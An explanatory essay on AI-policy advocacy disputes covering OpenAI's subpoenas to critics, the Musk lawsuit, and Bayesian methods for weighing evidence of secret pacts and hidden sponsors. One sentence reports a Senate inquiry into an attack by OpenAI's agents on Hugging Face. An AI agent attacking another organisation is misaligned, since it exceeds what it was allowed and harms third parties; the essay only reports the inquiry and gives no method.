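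Records from one case often end up in another. Greg Brockman's private journal came to light in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to hand it over in a copyright case, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). In May 2026 the same judge also ordered OpenAI to produce the depositions of Brockman, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella from Musk's case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

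Musk's lawsuit also revealed that he had privately approached a rival. Malay Mail (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Musk had tried to enlist Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in his bid to buy OpenAI earlier that year. Zuckerberg did not join. A critic who knew only about the approach might have claimed that the two men were working together.

Legislators can also demand documents, and employees can leak them. Leaks are faster than lawsuits, but they often leave out the surrounding messages, and the people named can dispute what the documents mean.

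### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents to test a claim of coordination. Musk had sued to stop the company from becoming a more conventional for-profit business, and OpenAI suspected that he was also behind some of the nonprofits opposing the change. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute and the San Francisco Foundation.

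OpenAI's subpoenas covered much more than records of Musk's money. OpenAI demanded that The Midas Project list every donor, with dates and amounts, and hand over everything it had about OpenAI's governance, which would have included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. OpenAI asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, which Encode had helped to pass. OpenAI also reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about the earlier bill SB 1047 and a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

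Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was defending itself against a competitor who wanted to damage it for his own profit. He said that Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring, and that the other groups had also seemed to oppose it and could in theory have had Musk's backing. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

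The groups denied any current connection to Musk. Nathan Calvin said Encode had no funding from Musk and no contact with him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston pointed out that the Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 in the previous year, so Musk would have had to be "very thrifty" if he were funding it. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

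OpenAI had better grounds for suspicion in some cases than in others. Musk had been an early donor to the Future of Life Institute, so it was reasonable to ask about later gifts. Encode had taken his side in court on one issue, which is weaker evidence. OpenAI had little evidence against the Midas Project except the group's criticism of the company.

OpenAI can fairly argue that Musk might have paid through intermediaries, so a question about direct gifts wouldn't reveal his funding. That may justify asking a group to name all its large donors. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed to know how Encode had lobbied for SB 53, unless OpenAI had reason to think Musk was involved in the lobbying. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit at all.

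In August 2025, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company said the court was reconsidering that permission because of how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge then blocked further requests about the offer and Meta's possible part in it until later in the case. That order did not cover the subpoenas to the nonprofits, and no ruling on those appears to be public.

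OpenAI does not seem to have published any evidence that Musk funded or directed these groups against it. The company had lawyers, legal powers and a strong motive to find some, so the absence of published evidence means more than it would if nobody had looked. But it isn't clear what each group searched for or handed over. Johnston had avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted when Field's article appeared in October.

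The search was expensive for the groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands of dollars or more. Insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, at least one of them because of the dispute. OpenAI called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation", according to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article critical of the company. The same article claims that Calvin received the fake interview request from Acutus, the site with AI reporters, months before his subpoena, but the subpoena came first, in 2025, and the Acutus email came in April 2026. That mistake could easily mislead an investigator looking for a campaign of escalating pressure.

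### What *Musk v. OpenAI* revealed

Musk lost the case on 18 May 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. The jury was advisory, but *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on the deadline, the verdict doesn't prove that OpenAI kept its promises or that Musk's account was false.

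The emails that became public through the case are more useful than the verdict. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He added that the project he had in mind would strongly support regulation. Altman was thus combining a safety argument with a race argument ten years before the election networks existed.

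Two years later, another founder, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that he and Brockman worried that a company structure could give Musk sole control of human-level AI. Sutskever reminded Musk that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AI dictatorship, which Musk feared Demis Hassabis might create. The founders distrusted Google and one another, and each could see himself as the safer person to be in charge.

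These emails are good evidence that the founders' talk of danger was more than advertising, because they talked the same way in private, before they had a product to sell. The emails also fit Prospect's suggestion that the two camps grew partly out of the same ideas. But Altman was seeking the support of a rich man known to fear AI, so he had a reason to emphasise danger even in private. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers argued the lawsuit was an attempt to slow down a competitor, which Musk denied.

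The founders' emails can't show whether safety and race groups made a deal in 2025 or 2026. Most of the well-known ones date from before 2019. The lawsuit was also about OpenAI's structure, so neither side had much reason to ask for messages between Leading the Future and Public First.

### What Congress has asked

The congressional inquiries into AI companies that made news in 2026 were mostly about other subjects. In May the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for documents on Altman's possible conflicts of interest, after reports that he had tried to get the company to back businesses he had invested in. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* notes that the committee described this as part of an investigation into nonprofits. The committee was examining whether money given to a charity had enriched insiders, not who paid for AI advocacy.

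In September a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, with answers due by 1 October. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) cast doubt on whether OpenAI would comply, because the company had given House members only some of the incident logs they had requested, a week late. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The letter from Representative Gooden's office about foreign influence was more relevant to the funding of AI's opponents, but it was a request to the Justice Department, not an inquiry with findings.

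Congress could investigate the money. The House Ways and Means Committee subpoenaed two left-wing nonprofits, BreakThrough News and The People's Forum, over funding connected to the businessman Neville Roy Singham. *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* (Dorgan, 2026) reports that both objected strongly. An inquiry into AI advocacy would meet the same objection, especially if it investigated only one camp. It would be more credible if Congress sent the same questions to Public First Action and Build American AI.

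### How long a secret lasts

No public document shows an agreement between the two camps. People who doubt the theory often say that someone would have talked by now. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to turn that intuition into a calculation. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that every conspirator has the same small chance $p$ of exposing the secret each year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. If $N$ people keep the secret for $t$ years, the chance that it comes out is:

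$$L = 1 - e^{-t\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)}$$

The expression $1-(1-p)^N$ is the chance that at least one of the $N$ people leaks in a year.

Grimes estimated $p$ from three secrets that came out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld treatment from black men with syphilis. He assumed each had at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it was exposed. For PRISM, he assumed 30,000 people and six years of secrecy, which gives about 4 leaks per million people per year. Tuskegee gives almost the same figure, while the FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives about 245.

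The formula in the original article was wrong for groups whose size changes. It implied that the chance of a secret having already come out could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Readers attacked the mathematics within days, and one commenter called the values that Grimes had put into it "completely unsupportable", as PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) records. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time:

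$$L = 1 - e^{-\int_0^t \left(1-(1-p)^{N(s)}\right)ds}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of conspirators at time $s$. For a group of constant size, this formula is the same as the first, so the correction doesn't affect the following example.

Suppose 50 people in the two camps knew about a pact for three years. If each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it per year, the chance that at least one would leak in a given year is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 0.395. The chance of exposure over three years is then:

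$$L = 1 - e^{-3 \times 0.395} \approx 0.69$$

The last column of the table shows how far three years without a leak should lower an initial 10 percent estimate that a pact exists. This assumes that nobody would have forged a leak if there were no pact.

| Chance that one person leaks in a year | Chance of exposure in three years | 10 percent suspicion falls to |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 in a million (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.06 percent | 10.0 percent |
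| About 245 in a million (his highest) | 3.6 percent | 9.7 percent |
| 1 in 100 (invented) | 69 percent | 3.3 percent |

Grimes's figures make silence almost worthless as evidence against a pact among 50 people. He wanted to rule out conspiracies involving thousands of scientists, and his article does not support the claim that small groups can't keep secrets.

The formula also gives odd results at the other extreme, because it treats the chance of a leak in a year, which can't exceed 1, as if it were the average number of leaks. With a million conspirators and Grimes's lowest leak rate, it gives the secret a 37 percent chance of surviving the first year. Multiplying together everyone's chances of staying quiet gives about 2 percent. In the example with 50 people and a 1 percent leak rate, this simpler method gives a 78 percent chance of exposure instead of 69 percent.

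The philosopher Kurtis Hagen has more basic objections. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) points out that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Nobody can count those that never did, so the true leak rate may be lower. Grimes also used the size of whole institutions, though only some of their staff could have known the secret, and this pushes his estimate down. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the estimated leak rate would be about 100 times higher. Grimes chose large numbers deliberately, to be generous to the conspirators, but nobody knows whether that makes up for leaving out the secrets that were kept.

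Hagen also denies that one leak is enough. Other insiders had described the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden, but he brought documents that were hard to dismiss. Peter Buxtun complained about the Tuskegee experiment for years before the press exposed it. In AI politics, Nathan Leamer's text messages about his group's funders also did not settle what part OpenAI played.

Some plots also need to stay secret only briefly, a point Hagen takes from the philosopher David Coady. A pact to influence the 2026 midterms would have had to stay secret only until November, and its members might not have cared much if it came out later.

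### Whether people in AI politics leak

The absence of leaks counts against a pact only if the people who would have known about it tend to leak. There is some evidence that people in AI politics do. Brockman's message to OpenAI staff about ending his donations became public in about three months. An SM4 employee told a journalist which client was behind SM4's influencer campaign. Jeff Alstott of RAND asked for privacy when he circulated his licensing proposal, but Politico had his email before the end of the year.

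The RAND case gives a very rough leak rate. If 40 people had the proposal and one leaked it after eight months, that is one leak in about 27 person-years, or nearly 4 percent per person per year. But this estimate has the same flaw Hagen found in Grimes's, since it is based on a secret that came out. The secret was also a policy proposal, and people would probably guard a secret pact with their opponents more carefully.

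Other secrets in the field have lasted longer. Public First Action's undisclosed donors and most of Urban Legend's clients are still unknown. Musk's approach to Zuckerberg apparently stayed private for months, until OpenAI revealed it in litigation. That approach may be the most relevant example, because it was a contact between rivals that few people needed to know about.

Researchers could estimate the leak rate more fairly by listing private deals and approaches that court records later revealed, then counting how many had already leaked. Lawsuits expose some secrets that nobody would have leaked, so this sample would be less biased towards groups that leak often. Nobody seems to have done this for AI companies and advocates.

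The number of people who would have had to know matters as much as the leak rate. The two election networks had coexisted for only about a year by the midterms. At a leak rate of 1 percent, a pact among 50 people would have had about a 33 percent chance of being exposed in that time, while a pact among four officers would have had only about a 4 percent chance. The lack of leaks is therefore modest evidence against an arrangement that dozens of staff would have had to carry out knowingly, if they would leak it as readily as their colleagues have leaked other things, but almost no evidence against a private understanding among a few leaders.

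## Weighing the evidence together

A lack of leaks counts slightly against a secret pact, and a funder with money on both sides counts slightly for one. To reach a verdict, an investigator has to combine such evidence without overweighting any of it. Probability theory supplies a method, and the arithmetic is easy, but choosing the numbers is much harder. The odds and ratios in the two worked cases below are illustrations, meant mainly to show which judgements affect the answer.

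### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule can compare two rival explanations of the same evidence. Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, applies it to the two sides' stories in a trial. With $H_1$ for coordination, $H_2$ for the rival explanation and $E$ for the evidence:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

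The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which compare the two explanations before anyone looks at the evidence. Odds of 1 to 19 mean a 5 percent chance. The second fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours coordination, one below 1 favours the rival explanation, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

A high ratio can still leave a claim unlikely. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) discusses a shooting in which the evidence that the suspect fired the gun has a ratio of 8. This evidence raises prior odds of 1 to 2 to 4 to 1, so the suspect probably fired the gun. But it raises prior odds of 1 to 10 to only 1 to 1.25, which is less than an even chance. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to treat the ratio as the odds of guilt. In its guidance *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator tells forensic experts in England and Wales to warn courts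 about this fallacy in their reports.

Two critics of the method, quoted by Lazic, object that the numbers are "literally just made up by the decision maker". Lazic replies that people who weigh evidence without numbers make the same judgements but leave them unspecified. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, likewise argues that the method exposes judgements researchers had to make anyway. This is a good reason to write the numbers down, but it doesn't make them accurate. An investigator should therefore try several values and trust only the conclusions that hold for all the reasonable ones.

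### Counting linked evidence once

Investigators may multiply likelihood ratios only if the items of evidence are independent, assuming either explanation is true. *A defense of Columbo* (2010) illustrates this with balls drawn from a box of unknown contents. If one white ball makes the first of two possible boxes 13 times more credible, two white balls make it 169 times more credible, but only if someone put the first ball back and shook the box before the second draw. Otherwise, the second draw might only repeat the first.

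Pieces of evidence about advocacy often repeat one another. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire report would be better evidence than two copies of one paper, but not as good as two reporters working separately.

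In a recent example, eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated, shared lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. The eight lawsuits therefore count as roughly one independent finding against the company.

The list of funders with ties to both safety work and AI companies has the same problem. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt all invested in Anthropic in 2021, when few other companies would have attracted investors who worried about AI. A single ratio of 1.5 for the whole group is therefore more reasonable than 1.5 for each, which multiplies to about 3.4.

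*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives in science, gives a simple model of the loss. Suppose $n$ items all measure the same thing and any two of them have correlation $\varrho$. They then carry only as much information as this many independent items:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\varrho}$$

Ten items of evidence with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent items, and adding more would never bring the total above 2. If each item has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiplying all ten gives about 58, but allowing for the correlation gives about 2.1. Nobody knows the correlation between, say, a shared donor and a shared consultant, so the formula is more useful as a warning against treating items as independent than as a way to calculate a corrected ratio.

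The safest approach is to judge linked items together by asking how probable the whole set would be under each explanation. Judging them together can also make the evidence stronger. Lazic gives the example of two witnesses who independently tell the same unusual story. Either might be lying, but two liars would be unlikely to invent the same odd details. Similarly, if two former employees of rival AI networks separately described the same strange clause in a pact, their accounts would deserve more weight together than if each were judged separately.

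### A secret agreement between the camps

The claim to test is that officers of Leading the Future and Public First secretly agreed to limit their fight over the 2026 midterms. The rival explanation is that the networks were real opponents, each with its own donors and reasons. The starting odds of 1 to 19 for a secret pact are an assumption, because nobody has measured how often political enemies make one.

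- **Shared funders, ratio 1.5.** No donor is known to have given to both networks, but several rich people and companies have ties to both safety work and AI development. A pact would make such ties a little more probable.
- **Heavy spending against each other, ratio 0.2.** The ratio treats the networks' $23 million fight over Alex Bores in Manhattan as five times more probable between real opponents than between partners.
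- **No document found, ratio 0.6.** If a pact had a 40 percent chance of coming to light by now, the chance of finding nothing would be 60 percent with a pact and close to 100 percent without one.

Multiplying gives:

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 1.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.0095$$

That is a probability of about 1 percent. The estimate is low largely because it started at 5 percent, and the three ratios together lowered it by only 4 percentage points.

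The next table varies both the starting point and the ratios. The column that favours a pact uses ratios of 3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the sceptical column uses 1, 0.05 and 0.5.

| Starting probability | Ratios favouring a pact | Original ratios | Sceptical ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 5 percent | 6.6 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 20 percent | 25 percent | 4.3 percent | 0.6 percent |
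| 50 percent | 57 percent | 15 percent | 2.4 percent |

The exact figure of 1 percent clearly does not hold, but a pact is still unlikely in every cell except one, which requires starting at even odds. Even odds don't suit this claim, because starting there for every pair of political enemies would mean assuming that half of the pairs had secret pacts. Lazic says even odds may often suit a court, but there two parties have each put forward a story.

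If only four officers knew, the ratio for finding no document would rise to 0.96 at the 1 percent annual leak rate used earlier, but the final probability would still be only about 1.5 percent. A believer might also narrow the claim to a pact that left out Manhattan, so that the spending no longer counts against it. But if one pact in ten would have exempted the most expensive race, the starting probability drops from 5 percent to 0.5 percent and the final probability is about half a percent, lower than before the claim was narrowed.

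Both networks' donor lists are also incomplete. Lazic suggests discounting incomplete evidence by raising its ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the combined ratio of 0.18 becomes 0.42, and the result is about 2 percent. The discount can move the result closer to the starting probability but not past it.

Some evidence that seems relevant should be left out of the calculation. The networks' withdrawal after the primaries, for example, has a likelihood ratio close to 1 because it has a plausible ordinary explanation. UA.News reports that Leading the Future thought money did more in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their views on AI. Guardrails Alliance's spending against Leading the Future's candidates is also weak evidence about whether Leading the Future has a pact with Public First, because Guardrails Alliance is a separate group.

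Checking the record before choosing a ratio can also prevent errors. Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms now has $200 million* reported that Leading the Future was supporting Bores. The federal filings behind Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* show that it opposed him. A reader who believed the first article would think both networks had backed Bores. If that reader gave the supposed alliance a ratio of 2 instead of 0.2, the final estimate would rise from about 1 percent to almost 9 percent.

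### An undisclosed sponsor

The claim that OpenAI sponsored the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition names one company and one group, so a single record can settle it. If 10 percent of new advocacy coalitions have a corporate sponsor they don't mention when they ask for support, the starting odds are 1 to 9. There seems to be no reliable figure for this percentage, but a researcher could estimate it by comparing a random sample of coalitions' emails with their state filings.

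An investigator who hadn't yet found the filing would have three obvious clues:

- The coalition's name closely matched the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which OpenAI supported.
- Its policy list also looked like that proposal, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*.
- OpenAI had promised at least $10 million for the ballot campaign, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*.

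If each of the three clues gets a ratio of 4, the combined ratio is 64, which raises the probability from 10 percent to 88 percent. But all three clues come from one public fact, that OpenAI was backing the act. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) had reported this, along with the proposal's main terms, when the company and Common Sense Media merged their rival measures. Parents who read about the act and liked it could have formed a group with the same name and policies. Even a match on small points would add little. For example, the merged measure left out a ban on smartphones in schools that Common Sense Media had originally wanted, but a press release had already made that omission public.

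The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the rival explanation. The matching name would be a remarkable coincidence for an unrelated children's charity, but it is unsurprising for independent supporters of the act. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that an alternative which merely denies the accusation tends to inflate the ratio. Against independent supporters, a ratio of 4 for all three clues together is generous.

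The California form that names OpenAI as the committee's sponsor is much stronger evidence. If an investigator would find such a form half the time when OpenAI was the sponsor, and one time in 1,000 when it wasn't (because of a false filing or a mix-up between committees), the likelihood ratio is 500.

| Starting probability | Three clues, multiplied | Three clues, judged together | Filing alone, ratio 100 | Filing alone, ratio 500 |
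|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 4 percent | 50 percent | 83 percent |
| 10 percent | 88 percent | 31 percent | 92 percent | 98 percent |
| 30 percent | 96 percent | 63 percent | 98 percent | 99.5 percent |

At every starting probability, the form shifts the estimate far more than the clues combined. The clues alone leave the claim anywhere from very unlikely to fairly likely, depending on a base rate that nobody has measured. With the form, the claim is at least as likely as not throughout the table, and usually close to certain.

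A conclusion that rests on a single strong item depends on that item being genuine. If investigators misread such records one time in 50, the ratio can't be higher than 50, however clear the form looks. Checking the committee's name, number and signature is therefore a better use of time than collecting a fourth or fifth clue. Articles that only retell the San Francisco Standard's investigation, such as Futurism's, don't help with this check.

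### Common errors

**Searching many pairs and reporting the striking one.** An article may be making this error if it describes one remarkable link without saying how many the writer checked. SWGDAM (2025), a group of forensic DNA experts that advises the FBI, cites a rule named after Alan Turing: when the accusation is false, a likelihood ratio of $x$ or more will turn up at most one time in $x$. Forty organisations form 780 pairs, so up to about eight innocent pairs could be expected to reach a ratio of 100. If an investigator expected only one of the 780 pairs to be coordinating, a pair with a ratio of 100 would have about an 11 percent chance of being that one.

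DNA laboratories see the same effect. In an example from SWGDAM, the highest ratio for a person whose DNA was not in the sample rose from 0.28 after tests on 1,000 profiles to 85 after 10,000 and 34,000 after 100,000.

**Treating a tie as direction** is the error of saying, for example, that one group "controls" another when the evidence is only a payment or an old job. Forensic scientists treat where a trace came from and what someone did as separate questions. A test may establish that blood on a coat is the victim's without showing how it got there. Similarly, the California form shows who sponsored the coalition but not who wrote its emails. Futurism's report that lawyers working for OpenAI founded the coalition is more direct evidence about control, and an investigator should grade it separately.

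**Applying the test to one camp only.** A quick check is to swap the names and see whether the writer would still accept the argument. Anyone who thinks Public First Action's unnamed donors prove a hidden plot has to say the same about Build American AI. Another sign is a long list of links with no evidence against coordination. SWGDAM tells laboratories to report ratios below 1 because these may help clear someone, and an investigator of advocates should likewise report evidence that points away from coordination.

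**Relying on an investigator with a stake.** DFRLab (2024), a research group that studies disinformation, built a public database that rates accusations of foreign interference in elections. An earlier version of its scoring gave accusers credit for having no direct financial interest in the finding, having varied and open funding, not strongly endorsing an ideology, and having no link to a political campaign. Few investigators in the AI dispute would get full marks, and Tyler Johnston and The Dossier's Jordan Schachtel would not.

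When an investigator has a stake in the outcome, readers should put less trust in what only the investigator could see, such as how they chose which posts to publish. The stake matters much less for a filing or a tracking link that anyone can check. Writers make a mistake when they repeat such an investigator's conclusion without mentioning the stake or looking at the records.

Reading every denial as confirmation is a mistake, because guilty and innocent people both usually deny accusations. If 90 percent of secret sponsors and 95 percent of innocent companies would issue a denial, the likelihood ratio is about 0.95, so a denial is slight evidence of innocence. Anyone who counts a denial against a company must also count a refusal to deny in its favor, which hardly anyone is willing to do. Detailed denials, such as Leading the Future's statement about Acutus, are more useful because outsiders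 can test them.

### A standard for reporting

Precise percentages would give readers the wrong idea of how much anyone knows about secret advocacy. The Forensic Science Regulator tells experts who rely on experience without data to state their conclusion in words and say what it rests on. Investigators can follow that advice by using the sums to test their reasoning and then publishing one of four verdicts:

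| Verdict | When to use it | Example | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | A checked record or an admission establishes the claim | OpenAI sponsored the children's coalition | Proof that the form was false or belonged to another committee |
| Probable | More likely than not with every reasonable set of numbers | The PR firm Novus was involved in Acutus | An invoice would raise it; records naming an unconnected owner would lower it |
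| Possible | More likely than not with some reasonable numbers but not others | One person ran both "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer" | Login records, or two identified owners with no contact |
| Unsupported | Less likely than not with every reasonable set of numbers | The two election networks had a secret pact | Authentic messages between their officers |

With the original numbers, a new piece of evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 106 just to make the pact as likely as not. An email thread recorded on both networks' servers could be that strong, but an anonymous screenshot probably couldn't, because it would be easy to forge.

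A claim can be unsupported without being disproved. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly distinguishes reporting that an examiner found none of a material, which is a fact, from saying that none was there, which may not be true. An investigator who has read only public filings should write that those filings contain no sign of a pact, and name the records that might show one.

Along with the verdict, a report should give:

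- the exact claim, with the parties and dates, and the rival explanation
- copies of the records, and a note of which sources merely repeat others
- how many people, groups or pairs the investigator searched
- the strongest evidence against the claim
- who paid for the investigation and what they could gain from it

Before publication, the accused should also see the specific allegations and the main records, and have enough time to answer. Model Republic allowed one night, which was too short for an investigation that was not urgent. If a group backs the claim and its alleged sponsor denies it, the article should include both answers.

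Reuters handled replies well in its October article about Greg Brockman's donation. It quoted OpenAI's statement that the gift was personal, reported that Brockman's spokesperson declined to comment, and noted that Leading the Future's statement did not address the donation. It also included a 2025 post in which Brockman said that being pro-AI did not mean being anti-regulation. The critic in the article, Charlie Blaettler, worked for Guardrails Alliance, which Reuters identified as a group formed to oppose Leading the Future.

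When the accused says nothing, the investigator has to supply the best innocent explanation and make clear that it is the investigator's own. The Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to do much the same when a suspect answers "no comment", and to offer to look again if the defence later gives its own account. An investigator should make that offer too and, if the accused's later account changes the verdict, publish the correction as prominently as the accusation.
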